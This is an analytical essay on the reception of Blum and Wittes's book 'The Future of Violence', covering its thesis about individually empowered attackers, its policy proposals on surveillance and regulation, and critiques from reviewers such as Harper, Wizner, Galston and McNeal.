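# Reception and critiques of Blum and Wittes's "The Future of Violence"

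## What the book claims, predicts and proposes

*The Future of Violence: Robots and Germs, Hackers and Drones* is about what happens to the state when ordinary people acquire powers of attack that only states once had. Basic Books published it on 10 March 2015. Gabriella Blum, who co-wrote it, was a professor of human rights and humanitarian law at Harvard Law School and had advised the Israel Defense Forces and Israel's National Security Council. Her co-author, Benjamin Wittes, was a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, and editor-in-chief of Lawfare, a website on law and national security.

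In *The Future of Violence*, Wittes and Blum ask how to govern a world where anyone can attack anyone else from anywhere. They begin with a claim about the threat, then present a theory of the state that draws most on the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, and end with proposals for law and policing. A reader can accept one of these and reject another, as some reviewers did.

### Two debates with the same content

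The project began by coincidence, when Wittes was trying to learn about cybersecurity and someone asked for a paper touching on biosecurity, a subject Wittes barely knew. At the book's launch on 11 March 2015, transcribed in Brookings' *Confronting National Security Threats in the Technology Age* (2015), Wittes recalled that specialists in the two fields were having the same debate, each as though the other field did not exist. Both groups feared that more and more people were becoming able to carry out devastating attacks, with less and less need for a state behind them. Both struggled with threats that crossed borders, and both thought the attribution problem, the difficulty of finding out who carried out an attack, was peculiar to their own field. Wittes began to suspect that the problem came with any technology that greatly strengthens individuals.

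The thesis was largely in place by December 2010, when Wittes (2010) printed the introduction to the biosecurity paper in *Two New Brookings Papers by Lawfare Authors*. According to Harvard Law School's *A Clear and Future Danger*, Blum's interest in the subject began with the targeted killings of the early 2000s and the thought that drones, unlike military aircraft, are available to everyone. She wrote the essay "Invisible Threats" for the joint project. In January 2013 Wittes summarised the whole argument in a short essay for the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford.

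Wittes had expected the book to end with a five-part plan. But Blum kept raising questions about jurisdiction that neither of them could answer at the level of policy, and the book became a work of political theory. Wittes told the launch audience that neither he nor Blum is a political theorist.

### From the technology to the state

Blum and Wittes use the term "technologies of mass empowerment" for technologies that give ordinary people great capacities, including the capacity to do harm. Their three main cases are networked computers, biotechnology and robotics. Wittes (2013), in *Hoover Task Force Short Essay #2*, listed the features these technologies share. Civilians develop them in the open, for peaceful or mixed purposes. The core knowledge and the components spread widely, so newcomers can start cheaply, and the networks involved make it hard to trace an attack quickly and authoritatively.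 Governments, by contrast, developed nuclear weapons in secret, and only a handful of states hold them.

Blum and Wittes infer the threat from the number of people who gain new capacities. If humanity at large is given new powers, they write, some people will certainly use them for evil. Jim Harper's hostile review in Cato Journal, *The Future of Violence* (2015), concedes that this is literally true but denies most of what they conclude from it.

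Distance then stops protecting people. At the book's launch, Blum said that a state used to face threats from the 192 other members of the United Nations. Taken to the extreme, it now faces threats from those 192 states, hundreds of thousands of companies and organisations, and seven billion people. She called this "a very extreme view", and it is best read as the limit toward which she and Wittes think things are moving. They call this condition "many-to-many threats". Defence spreads in the same way, because private companies and individuals hold so much of the knowledge and machinery it requires.

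The argument then becomes political. Hobbes held that people give up some of their liberty to a powerful state, the Leviathan, in return for protection. If the state can no longer protect them, it is unclear why they should keep their side of the bargain. Relations between states also come under strain. International law gives each state nearly complete authority inside its borders and very little outside them. Blum argued that this arrangement makes sense if states are the most powerful actors and each can police its own territory, and she thought both assumptions were weakening.

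The authors explained all this at the launch mostly through cases. Wittes took three real events and changed one fact in each.

The first was the 2010 explosion of the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. According to Wittes, the working hypothesis of much of the federal government for a time was that someone had blown it up on purpose. Had that been true, it would have been the most significant attack on the United States since 11 September 2001, and a private company would have run the defence of the coastline while officials rated its performance. The example doesn't depend on computers, germs or robots, and it bears much more on who defends a country than on who can attack one.

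For the second, Wittes turned to the anthrax letters of October 2001. The sender labelled the envelopes and told the recipients to take penicillin. If the sender had wanted to kill as many people as possible, many would already have been infected by the time the first fell ill. Wittes had imagined a version of this attack that used a drone, and a molecular biologist laughed at it as a wild overinvestment in technology. The answer makes the danger look worse, but also less dependent on the new machines.

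Luis Mijangos, the third case, was a hacker in southern California who practised sextortion, which means threatening to publish sexual images to force victims to supply more. The Justice Department's *Orange County Man Who Admitted Hacking Into Personal Computers Sentenced* (2011) describes how Mijangos disguised malicious software as popular songs and videos, took control of victims' webcams and microphones, and then sent the software to their contacts under their names. Investigators linked the infected machines to about 230 people, at least 44 of them juveniles. (Wittes told the audience that about half the victims were underage, a much higher share than these figures give, though prosecutors said that many victims remained unidentified.) A federal judge sentenced Mijangos to six years in prison. Had he worked from a country with weak police or an unhelpful government, American law might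 never have reached him.

Blum had a real case of roughly that kind. Around the start of 2012, a hacker using the name OxOmar published the card details of thousands of Israelis and called for Israel's destruction. OxOmar claimed 400,000 cards, but the card companies counted 14,000, according to *'Saudi hacker' publishes Israeli credit card details* (2012). Attacks on Israeli websites followed. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer hackers continue assault on Israeli websites* (2012) suggests the damage was modest. A flood of traffic closed the Tel Aviv stock exchange's website for hours and the airline El Al took its site down as a precaution, but trading and flights continued.

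Nobody established who OxOmar was. Blum gave the conventional view that he was a 19-year-old Saudi working from a café in Mexico. An Israeli student quoted in Ynet's *Saudi hacker's identity uncovered?* had made a similar claim, that the culprit was a 19-year-old café employee from Mexico. On the conventional view, three states could claim jurisdiction: Israel as the victim, Saudi Arabia as the country of citizenship, and Mexico as the place from which the attack came. Blum said that international law supports all three claims to varying degrees, and so in a way supports none. Meanwhile, Israeli hackers took revenge on uninvolved Saudis. The case is weak evidence of how much harm one person can do, but much better evidence of how little a victim's government can do about an attacker abroad, even when the harm is small.

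### Liberty and security as a hostile symbiosis

Blum and Wittes reject the idea that people must trade away more liberty for security if protection is getting harder. Their alternative comes from an earlier Brookings paper by Wittes, *Against a Crude Balance*, which argues at length against picturing liberty and security as two pans of a scale, where more of one means less of the other. At the launch, Wittes said that Somalia would be the freest place in the world if less government meant more liberty, and that North Korea would be the safest if less liberty meant more security.

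Hostile symbiosis, a term from an old source in evolutionary biology that Wittes credits an acquaintance with suggesting, replaces the balance metaphor. Liberty and security need each other to exist, but each can also damage the other in some circumstances. A person in constant danger has no meaningful liberty, and a population without liberty is at the mercy of its rulers. The Somalia comparison refutes the crude idea of a scale, but it is less useful for judging whether a particular wiretapping law, in a country that already has courts and police, takes away more freedom than it secures. Wittes partly concedes this by calling the balance metaphor "not quite wrong" though "entirely inadequate".

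The metaphor allows for surveillance that adds to liberty. Wittes's main example is the policing of a platform, meaning any shared system that people use for commerce, communication or travel. Kathryn Urban, in American University's *Book Review*, retells the book's version, in which Rome built roads for soldiers and citizens, bandits used them too, and patrols made them safe to travel again. The modern equivalent is airport screening, which intrudes on passengers but lets them fly without fear.

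### The proposals

After so much doubt about the state, the conclusion is friendly to it. "The leviathan is still the best friend we've got," the authors write, in a line that the political theorist William Galston read back to them at the launch. Their reason, in Urban's account, is that only states have both the ability to disrupt and deter attacks and the incentive to cooperate across borders in stopping them. The main proposals are these:

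- Governments should have more power to conduct surveillance, including the collection of metadata (records of who contacted whom and when), under checks such as a ban on discrimination. Blum told Harvard Law School that she accepts such surveillance within bounds if it protects her from little brothers, the many private people, groups and companies able to spy on or harm others, who answer to nobody in the way a democratic government does.
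- Firms that make or distribute cyber, biological and robotic components should have to build in safety features, as carmakers must fit airbags.
- The law should set standards of liability for software, so that manufacturers as well as users bear the risks of a product.
- Governments should regulate through the companies that stand between them and the public. Wittes described this as a change already well advanced, whose implications nobody had thought through.
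- States should share more intelligence and let foreign police operate on their territory, perhaps with a multinational force.
- Rich states should help weak ones to police themselves, as a matter of self-interest more than charity.

It is a little uncertain how firmly Blum and Wittes hold these proposals. The publisher advertises the book as "an authoritative blueprint". Austin's (2015) review for computer security specialists, also titled *The Future of Violence*, found that Blum and Wittes map out options and avoid prescribing solutions, which fits better with Wittes's account of the abandoned five-part plan.

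### Thought experiments, hedges and forecasts

Two scenarios from the book drew a good deal of attention. In one, a business rival on holiday in Provence uses a spider-sized robot to kill someone at home. In the other, a graduate student secretly re-creates smallpox and sets off an epidemic among people with no immunity. Neither is a forecast in the ordinary sense, but Wittes and Blum (2015) wanted readers to take them seriously, and in *Wall Street Journal Essay Adapted from "The Future of Violence"* called them "neither especially improbable nor particularly futuristic". A scenario can remain possible for decades without happening, so the fact that neither has happened yet refutes very little.

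The authors also hedged the thesis itself. Wittes said at the launch that they did not claim the many-to-many world had arrived, only that it was approaching at "some rather rapid pace", with no date attached. Blum said that technology does far more good than harm, and that its biggest winners may still turn out to be states; who gains more from the arms race was, to her, an open question. The book's conclusion opens with a warning that "much of it may be out of date" by the time anyone reads it. Taken together these hedges protect the general thesis from almost any single event. The narrower forecasts are easier to check, though several come from the authors' earlier essays or from the launch and not from the book:

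1. Private people and militant groups will arm drones. In 2013 Wittes asked how long it would take a gun enthusiast to mount a handgun on one, a job within reach of a competent layperson with a few thousand dollars. In 2015 Blum pointed to drones in the hands of the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, which had so far done little harm, and said "I think it's going to change."
2. Insect-sized drones will be operational by 2030. Blum gave this date in the essay that Wittes (2012), in *Gabriella Blum on Spiders and "Invisible Threats"*, reprinted in part, and attributed it to "uncertain estimates". The authors also expect ordinary people to harass their rivals with tiny drones before long, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Future of Violence*.
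3. Societies will have to confront the power of individuals to cause epidemics "by 2025, if not far sooner". Wittes wrote this in 2010, with the qualifier "likely".
4. Cyber attacks by non-state actors will do more damage. Blum had in mind Hamas and its sympathisers, whose attacks on Israel she described as frequent and so far barely noteworthy. Uthoff (2015), in *The Future of Violence*, a favourable review, adds finance, power, transport and communications as possible targets. Blum also expected that driverless cars, if they became common, would be open to tampering that could cause mass accidents.
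5. Remote tools will bring in new kinds of attackers. Blum expected the old forms of violence to continue, with an added group of people who would never assault anyone face to face but will do harm through a computer.
6. More states will use force and apply their laws beyond their borders. Blum predicted more targeted killings, by a growing number of powerful countries as well as the United States.
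7. International cooperation in policing and intelligence will increase at the same time. This is partly a recommendation, since Blum also said that states would *have to* cooperate to avoid a "Wild West".
8. Private companies will take on a larger share of defence, and private people will retaliate across borders when their governments do not, as the Israeli hackers did.
9. People who fear their fellow citizens more than their government will tolerate stronger police powers. Lieutenant Colonel Cameron Pringle draws this from the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Future of Violence*, and words it as something that may happen gradually.

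## Is the threat real? Reviewers on the claim that anyone can attack anyone

Most reviewers accepted the claim about the threat and criticized the remedies or the prose instead. The two who panned the book objected to Wittes and Blum's initial argument that the spread of technology creates a danger large enough to justify rethinking the state.

### The verdicts

The Daily Beast's review, *Will You Be Murdered By a Robot?* (2015), called the book frightening but not fear-mongering. It noted that Wittes and Blum do not argue that any particular horror is imminent. They assume that something of the kind is almost bound to happen, and ask how to make it rarer and less severe.

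Other favourable reviewers also took the premise as given. Uthoff, who helped run a cyber programme at George Washington University, strongly recommended the book in the Washington Independent Review of Books. Austin urged readers of Cipher, the IEEE's newsletter for computer security specialists, to buy it, despite disagreeing with many of its proposals. In Strategic Studies Quarterly, a US Air Force journal, Pringle thought some of the hypothetical cases might seem far-fetched but found the overall vision "both compelling and frightening". A futurist in the Stanford Social Innovation Review covered it with *Future Crimes*, Marc Goodman's more detailed book on much the same dangers, and treated universal vulnerability as a consequence of universal connection. None of these reviewers tested the claim against a record of attacks. They retold the examples and found them plausible, which is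 reasonable in a short review but adds little evidence for the claim.

The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews was cooler, but criticized the writing, finding the questions fascinating and the treatment dry, legalistic and beyond most lay readers. The reviewer even likened Blum and Wittes to a prophet who turned out to be right, calling the book "a thoughtful yet obscure Cassandra warning".

Matt Welch, of the libertarian magazine Reason, reviewed the book for the Wall Street Journal and reprinted the opening of his review in Reason under the title *Is That a Nuke in Your Pocket*. Wittes and Blum ask readers to imagine billions of people carrying nuclear weapons in their pockets. Welch recommended the book to anyone who did not find this "bonkers". He thought it showed that Washington regards widely available technology "with a distrust bordering on panic". Harper, of the Cato Institute, a libertarian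 think tank, hoped the book belonged to "a bygone era of threat exaggeration".

The thought experiment is weak because it assumes everyone already has a working weapon, when most people lack the training, materials and luck to carry out a massacre. Calling it bonkers does not refute it, because thought experiments don't have to be realistic.

Both hostile reviewers worked for libertarian organisations, and distrust of government may have made them quick to doubt a threat that seems to call for more government. But politics does not fully explain the book's reception. Ben Wizner, who directed the American Civil Liberties Union's project on speech, privacy and technology, told the launch audience at Brookings that the scenarios were not "so far-fetched". He liked the book but raised harder questions about it than either hostile reviewer did.

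The publisher's page quotes praise from the Financial Times ("original and insightful"), the Washington Post ("lively and often terrifying") and Foreign Affairs ("a careful, sophisticated analysis"). These quotes deserve little weight because the publisher selected them, and they don't show whether the reviewers also had reservations.

Lawfare is an even weaker measure of the book's reception, because Wittes edited it. It mostly carried Blum and Wittes's own posts and recordings of their appearances. Poplin (2015), in *The (Very Bright) Future of Violence*, introduced a recording of the Brookings launch. Wittes posted a radio interview in *"The Future of Violence" on Diane Rehm* (2015) and a University of Texas talk in *A Lecture on "The Future of Violence"* (2015). Some recognition came from further away when Wittes and Blum gave the 2015 Palmer Prize lecture at Chicago-Kent College of Law.

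### From the capacity to the deed

Harper begins with a Memorial Day 2015 headline from the Drudge Report, a news site: "Drone Hits 2 People during Parade". The owner of a small drone had lost control of it above a parade in Marblehead, Massachusetts. The drone ran into a building, then struck a man on the head and bounced off another person's shoulder as it fell. The injured man declined treatment, and the police described the operator as very apologetic and embarrassed.

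Harper uses the anecdote to argue that a greater capacity for evil need not lead to evil acts. New tools reach everyone, most people are "nice", and incentives and laws help keep them that way. When a danger does develop, defences soon follow. Harper therefore thinks Wittes and Blum propose a great deal of rethinking based on a premise they have not established.

The remark about nice people doesn't rebut Wittes and Blum, because they fear the rare exception, not the average person. But people who are able to do harm don't necessarily do it. Wittes and Blum say that some people will certainly misuse new powers, which would be true whether the result was one extra murder or a million.

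Wittes had already given a good example of defences following dangers, though to make a different point. About a year before the launch, someone attacked Lawfare by flooding it with traffic. The attacks were too small to interest the police, so Wittes hired Cloudflare, a web security company. He bitterly resented having to pay, and took the episode as a sign that little brothers all over the world can now censor people. The episode also suggests that a small website could buy protection without waiting for the state.

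That kind of recovery requires the first attack to be survivable. Harper allowed that an engineered disease might do extraordinary damage before any protection took effect, but wrote that even against this threat, defences exist or are on the way, such as controlled access to essential tools and surveillance of people in the field.

By making this exception, Harper concedes a good deal. Engineered disease is the most frightening prospect in the book, and Harper would defend against it with regulation and surveillance, as Wittes and Blum recommend. Specialists also disagreed about how to handle the danger. The Daily Beast cites the book's example of a 2011 dispute over research into making bird flu more contagious among humans. Some scientists argued that nature might produce such a strain anyway, so creating it first was a sensible precaution. Others feared that publishing the research would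 show terrorists how to make it.

Harper also cited Milton Leitenberg of the University of Maryland, who argued in 2010 that the attention given to biological weapons after September 2001 had encouraged non-state actors to pursue them. If Leitenberg was right, warnings like the book's could have the same effect.

### Why there is not more violence already

At Brookings, Wizner accepted that people could already do terrible things and asked why they so seldom did. Educated members of a Japanese cult released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway and killed about a dozen people. Separatists armed with knives killed about three times as many at a Chinese railway station. The book notes that the machete was the weapon of choice in Rwanda. If simple weapons can kill on this scale and few people use them, a lack of weapons probably doesn't explain why attacks are rare. Wizner thought motives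 mattered more. Terrorism usually serves a political purpose, and killing as many people as possible would often defeat it.

Wittes found the question mysterious, and more so the more one reads about what is technically possible. Given the possibilities, the terrorist groups looked "so unambitious". He offered two explanations, the first with some hesitation.

Perhaps very few people want to end the world. Even fewer also have the training to do it, and those few are more likely than average to do crazy things that get them arrested. Wittes called this a reassuring answer.

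The other explanation is that terrorists tend to repeat whatever worked last time. Suicide bombing went from almost unknown to the preferred method within a few years, after Hezbollah used it with modest success and Hamas learned to organise it on a large scale in 1994 and 1995. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, was a rare inventor, but much of what al-Qaeda attempted afterwards still involved aeroplanes.

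If almost nobody has both the will and the skill to attack, Blum and Wittes's case is weaker, because the number of people with new powers is a poor guide to the danger until someone estimates how many have both. Attackers' habit of imitation would explain why there have been few such attacks so far, but one success could teach everyone else. Wizner argued that if terrorists lack imagination, publishing a book of scenarios does "a profound disservice". Wittes replied that he and Blum had worried about that.

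Harper described the same hijackers as "dimwitted thugs carrying box-cutters", whom frightened Americans had mistaken for an advance party of bioweapons scientists. Wittes thought they had reimagined the available tools in a very impressive way. Both can be right, since the tools were crude and the plan made them deadly. But this fits poorly with a theory that attributes the danger to advanced technology.

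Blum agreed that nobody needs new technology to be violent, but she predicted that remote tools will add attackers who would avoid face-to-face violence. She suggested that Luis Mijangos, the sextortionist, might not have been comfortable looking through windows as a Peeping Tom. This was a guess, since she said she knew nothing about him as a person, but the mechanism is plausible and is a good reply to Wizner for crimes like sextortion. It is less convincing for killing, because someone who shrinks from physical contact may also shrink from causing deaths at a distance.

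### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers make the disagreement easier to see. Let

expected attackers = people able to attack × share of them willing to attack

and suppose that one person in ten million is willing. If 10,000 people are able, the expected number of attackers is 0.001. If 100 million are able, it is 10. Provided people make up their minds separately, the chance that at least one attacker exists is about 0.1 per cent in the small group and more than 99.99 per cent in the large one. Human nature is the same in both. The spread of ability has turned a remote possibility into a near certainty, and this is the best case for the authors' inference.

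It depends on a hidden assumption. One in ten million is the share of willing people in the whole population, and the calculation applies it unchanged to the people who are able. That treats ability and intent as independent, which is what the two sides dispute. With 100 million able people, the result changes like this:

| Assumed link between ability and intent | Share willing | Expected attackers |
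|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million | 10 |
| Able people are 100 times less willing | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 |
| Able people are 10 times more willing | 1 in 1 million | 100 |

The incentives and laws Harper cites probably affect trained people with careers to lose the most, which would lower the figure towards 0.1. Blum's point about distance raises it towards 100. Wittes's reassuring answer could hold even if there were no link, but it would then be reassuring only while the training stays rare.

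The formula also counts people who would try to attack rather than attacks that succeed. If ten people each try once and defences stop 99 of every 100 attempts, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1. That would be an excellent record against the theft of webcam pictures, but it might still be intolerable for a pathogen that could kill millions.

### Hackers and plagues in one argument

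Wizner asked whether threats as different as cyber attacks and engineered diseases belong in the same conversation. Cyber attacks cause harm, but nobody could plausibly argue that they threaten human existence. Yet Wittes had just raised the possibility of a "species-ending" engineered disease, a description he borrowed from the technologist Nathan Myhrvold.

Blum agreed that the threats were very different. She said that she and Wittes had kept the worst case from dominating the discussion because they wanted to talk about harms that were more mundane and more likely. They hoped to avoid what Wizner had called the One Percent Doctrine, the idea that a severe enough threat requires action even if it is remote. Wizner feared that discussing the threats together would have the opposite effect, because talk of extinction could bring the politics of panic to hacking and drones, for which governments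 have workable responses. Wittes called this "a very legitimate concern" and did not try to rebut it.

The objection seriously weakens the claim about the threat. The frequent cases come from hacking and the catastrophic ones from biology, so a reader who combines them sees a danger that seems both common and devastating. None of the real cases that Wittes and Blum described at the launch was both. In Austin's summary, malware requires only the basic tools of software development, and Wittes and Blum judge that the same is becoming true of biotechnology and drones. The claim about biotechnology is a forecast of how easy laboratory work will become, and evidence about hackers cannot establish it. Harper wanted separate books on specific technologies, each carefully analyzing what existing laws and institutions fail to prevent, which is the better way to measure risk.

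The legal part of the argument holds even if the harms are not equally grave. A government that cannot reach an attacker abroad has the same problem whether the attacker stole card numbers, as OxOmar did, or released a virus. Wittes and Blum need the comparison between fields to show that attribution and jurisdiction are general difficulties.

### Whether states catch up

At Brookings, Galston doubted that technology would give attackers a lasting advantage. He argued that it can strengthen insurgents and others who cause disorder first, but functioning states usually catch up a little later, and the balance of power returns to roughly where it started. He pointed to Egypt, where the old order was back in power four years after the "Facebook Revolution" in Tahrir Square. He added that Chinese dissidents would say they had been doing well online five or ten years earlier but had since lost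 control of the medium.

Blum had already conceded much of this by saying that states might be the biggest winners. Pringle also read the book as allowing for super-empowered states as well as individuals, though with the balance shifting towards individuals. But Galston's examples don't quite fit, because they show the governments of Egypt and China overcoming political opponents, and a state can be very good at that and still fail to protect its people from a hacker or a poisoner.

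Galston's other example was Islamic State, which then held territory in Iraq and Syria. In Galston's reading, its leaders had criticized al-Qaeda on traditional grounds, arguing that a movement is nothing without territory, a monopoly of violence and the capacity to collect taxes. They killed with knives, and new technology mainly increased the number of people who saw the killings. Blum added that technology had also changed recruitment. Galston agreed, but thought that older social networks would have recruited nearly as well. His overall view was that "there's less new here than meets the eye".

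This is good evidence that ambitious armed groups still want to become states, but it has little bearing on lone attackers, who don't need territory or taxes. Wittes answered that individuals might engineer microbes that nobody could treat, and that no society had faced such a threat. When Galston objected that nuclear weapons could also end the species, Wittes and Blum replied that only a handful of states held them, while the biological capacity was spreading to far more people, whom nobody regularly watched.

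This reply is effective for engineered disease. Galston's balance may return eventually, but an epidemic could do all its damage before then. The reply is weaker for drones and hacking, where states have time to learn from early attacks. It also relies on what is possible, which leaves open Wizner's question about who would do it. Wittes would not go into the details because C-SPAN, a public affairs broadcaster, was going to show the event, and he told sceptics to read the scientific literature. That was responsible, but it meant the audience had to take the crucial step in the argument on trust.

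### Cronin and Bostrom on the same premise

Two later writers argued separately for the parts that Wizner wanted to keep apart. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a security scholar, writes about cheap weapons that people have actually used. In *Power to the People* (2020), she distinguishes closed technologies that states keep to themselves, such as nuclear weapons, from open ones that anyone can buy and adapt. Her main historical cases are dynamite and the Kalashnikov rifle. In the decades after Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, bombers used it in 52 countries, and Cronin presents data in which attacks rise as its price falls.

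This record is evidence that access makes a difference, although a correlation with price does not show why people attacked. In a 2021 review, Luigi Lonardo similarly complained that Cronin implied the causal mechanism without spelling it out. Her theory also offers an answer to Wizner's question about knives and machetes. According to the theory, the weapons that spread among violent groups are cheap, simple, easy to hide and usually not at the cutting edge. By that standard, an off-the-shelf drone is much more likely to spread than a re-created smallpox virus.

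In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an extreme case, a more careful version of the pocket nuclear weapons that Welch mocked. Bostrom directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose staff The Daily Beast's reviewer had teased for making a nice living out of scenarios of mass death. He imagines that physics had allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of metal, some glass and an electric current. Most people would never do it, but Bostrom assumes that any large population includes an "apocalyptic residual", a few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. If the weapon were this easy to make, those few people would be enough to do it.

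Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued invention will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing individual acts of destruction and at acting together. He did not say that a technology that does this already exists.

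## The state, surveillance and regulation: disputes over the remedies

At the Brookings launch, Galston said the book had a "split personality" about the future of the state. The introduction struck him as *1984* in reverse, with citizens gaining power at the state's expense. But some 250 pages later, the authors embrace the Leviathan with little reluctance as the best friend people have.

The two halves can be reconciled, because the introduction compares the state with its own past, while the conclusion compares it with the alternatives. A government may protect people less well than it did in 1990 and still do it better than a software company or a private militia could. But the best available protector may not protect people well enough to justify the liberty they give up. More power over people at home may also do little against an attacker abroad. So Blum and Wittes need to show that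 each new power would restore some of the protection that people have lost.

Galston also discussed the sociologist Max Weber's definition of the modern state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate violence within a territory. He said no state has ever achieved this ideal. No government can guarantee every citizen's safety, so people keep a right to defend themselves when it cannot or will not help. States keep the same right against each other, so there has always been a limit to what a government can tolerate on its own soil before its neighbours may respond. On this view, the problem Blum and Wittes describe is an old one that is getting worse.

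This weakens Blum and Wittes's claim to novelty, but someone still has to decide how much harm justifies crossing a border. Galston gave the example of Chinese factories, which pollute American air but do not give the United States a right to bomb them. OxOmar's theft of card numbers presumably would not justify the use of force either. Self-defence therefore does not help against the small, frequent attacks for which the authors have the best evidence.

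The Financial Times critic liked the theory better. In the review, which Euro2day reposted as *'The Future of Violence', by Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum*, the critic called the use of Hobbes, Locke and Weber impressive and thought it set the book apart from the many dire warnings about cyber attacks.

### Does surveillance protect the platform?

Blum and Wittes's case for surveillance rests on examples of policing that made a platform safe to use, such as Roman road patrols and airport screening. A short review in Professional Security, a trade magazine, also mentions the Pinkerton detective agency, which dealt with robbers on the American railroads. Harvard Law School's *Power and Peril to the People* adds credit card companies' monitoring of transactions for fraud, for which customers are generally grateful. Blum and Wittes think "privacy" is a bad name for what people want to protect,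 since people routinely exchange data about themselves for services.

These are fair examples of surveillance that adds to freedom, but they differ in important ways from the collection of phone metadata. An airline passenger can see the scanner, knows roughly what the guards are looking for, and is done in a few minutes. A cardholder can change banks. An intelligence agency that stores everyone's call records works in secret, and nobody can opt out. Its programme might still be worth having, but the airport example isn't evidence for that.

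Blum told the Brookings audience that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, had "a free pass" to read all her emails. She worried more about her colleagues reading them or teenagers hacking her account. She called this a matter of personal sensibility, and conceded that John Locke was right, against Hobbes, to see the ruler as a danger too. Personal sensibility is a poor guide, because a Harvard professor has much less to fear from the government than a dissident. Blum did see a gap in the existing protections. She doubted that the United States could keep treating the privacy of Germans or Argentinians as none of its concern.

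Wizner accepted much of the attack on the balance metaphor, but thought that some conflicts were real and that Blum and Wittes had overlooked an important one, between security and surveillance. To listen in on a communications system, a government often has to find weaknesses in it and keep them open, or create new ones, which damages the platform the surveillance is supposed to protect. Wizner credited this point to books by Susan Landau and Bruce Schneier, security specialists who were then writing for Lawfare.

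Encryption backdoors are the clearest case. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A backdoor is a deliberate way around this, built so that a company can comply with a warrant, but anyone who discovers or steals the means of using it can get in too. Wizner said that almost all technologists reject the idea of a "golden key" that would admit the police but keep out criminals and foreign governments. Yahoo's technology chief had recently asked the NSA's director what the company should do when China, where it also operated, presented its own warrant.

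Wizner weighed the tradeoff using an argument from Richard Clarke, a former White House security official who served on President Obama's panel reviewing the NSA. Clarke had told Congress that protecting American systems from China mattered more than breaking into Chinese ones, because Americans had more worth stealing. Wizner conceded that there were valid arguments on both sides, since a secure product can prevent investigators from carrying out a lawful warrant.

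Wittes said that the two of them disagreed "a great deal" about how much access governments should have through companies, but did not answer the technical objection. Instead, he recalled an earlier panel at which someone, probably Schneier, asked a Yahoo representative whether the company would give up the ability to read its own systems if it could. The representative was horrified, because people used those systems for all sorts of abuse that Yahoo did not want to host. The story is a reminder that people are harmed through systems that companies cannot read, and Luis Mijangos's targets would have wanted somebody to be able to investigate.

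Wizner has the stronger argument on backdoors, and Blum and Wittes's own premises support it. If the power to attack is spreading to everyone, so is the power to exploit a deliberate weakness. Later events also support his argument. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency announced that hackers working for China had broken into American telecommunications companies and copied information that the police had requested under court orders. But the objection doesn't apply to every kind of surveillance. Phone companies already hold records of who called whom and can hand them over without weakening encryption, so the case against collecting metadata has to rest on privacy and the abuse of power.

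### Cars, guns and overreaction

Wizner's larger worry was political. Wittes and Blum discuss resilience for a few pages, mainly as an engineering matter of stronger buildings and better-prepared emergency services. Wizner wanted politicians to admit publicly that some threats are permanent but not existential. In Wizner's view, American leaders since 2001 had looked stronger the more afraid they were, and the results included secret prisons and the invasion of Iraq.

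Wizner offered cars as a counterexample. They had killed between 30,000 and 50,000 Americans a year for as long as anyone had kept count, and he thought that automatic speeding tickets, more checkpoints and a breathalyser in every ignition could cut the number to perhaps 2,000. Americans had decided that this was not worth the loss of freedom, and he thought they were probably right. He argued that nobody reasoned this way after an attack that killed three people in Boston or twelve in Paris.

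Blum and Wittes agreed with much of this criticism. Wizner said that their conclusion dealt "very masterfully" with the danger of overreaction, which they treat as no less serious than the danger of doing nothing. Blum pointed out that the United States tolerates 13,000 to 17,000 homicides a year, while a single terrorist attack that kills far fewer people alarms the whole country. The comparison with cars is persuasive for attacks of that size but fails for an engineered epidemic, because road deaths are roughly the same from year to year and nobody expects them to rise a thousandfold.

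Wittes used cars to make nearly the opposite point. The American constitution protects the right to own a gun but not the right to drive. Drivers need insurance and a licence that the state can take away, their cars must carry a registration that others can read from a distance, and they may have to pay for any damage they cause. Societies can therefore choose how freely to let people use a dangerous technology, and they have regulated cars a good deal without much loss of liberty. Both uses of the example are sound, since Wizner's concerns how far regulation should go and Wittes's concerns whether to regulate at all.

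### Who checks the regulators?

The fullest response to *The Future of Violence* from a legal scholar, Gregory McNeal's *Deference, Power, and Emerging Security Threats* (Texas Law Review, 2017), takes up this question. McNeal, a law professor at Pepperdine University, reviewed the book together with David Rudenstine's *The Age of Deference*, a history of how American judges have deferred to the executive on national security since the Second World War.

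McNeal concentrated on what Wittes and Blum call direct regulation, the power to require, forbid, license and punish. They value it partly because it lets officials investigate. A complex set of rules gives the authorities a "hook". If handling a certain pathogen requires a licence, for example, officials can question someone who lacks one without first proving a plot. McNeal found this compelling but thought the proposals had "an air of overregulation and overcriminalization". If there are so many rules that everyone is probably breaking one, the government can choose whom to pursue. People tolerate this on the roads, where the penalty is usually a fine. Security offences can carry years in prison, so Wittes's comparison with driving fails where abuse would do the most harm.

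McNeal complained that Blum and Wittes put much more effort into countering threats than into preventing overreach. McNeal wanted Congress to write limits into law rather than rely on stronger judicial review of every new power, since Rudenstine's history suggests that judges would defer anyway. This is the most useful criticism any reviewer made of the proposals, because McNeal accepts the need for new powers and asks for something specific in return. Its weakness is that Congress, by Rudenstine's account, also neglects its national security responsibilities.

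McNeal was friendlier to making companies pay for insecure products. Wittes and Blum want liability for those who "negligently or recklessly introduce vulnerabilities into platforms", and they adopt a suggestion from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that an insurance market would follow. Insurers would spread the cost of failures and presumably charge careless firms more. Wittes and Blum also want to hold "gatekeepers" responsible, meaning parties that can disrupt a crime by refusing their services. They compare this to health and safety law, which already works largely through intermediaries.

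Few other legal scholars seem to have responded at any length. Andreas Kuersten wrote two pages on the book in the journal Terrorism and Political Violence in 2017. Chicago-Kent College of Law awarded it the 2015 Palmer Prize, for scholarship on the tension between civil liberties and national security, making Blum the first person to win the prize twice. The choice is a little surprising, since the book recommends more surveillance. It shows that some lawyers took the book's argument about liberty seriously, but it does little to settle whether the safeguards are adequate.

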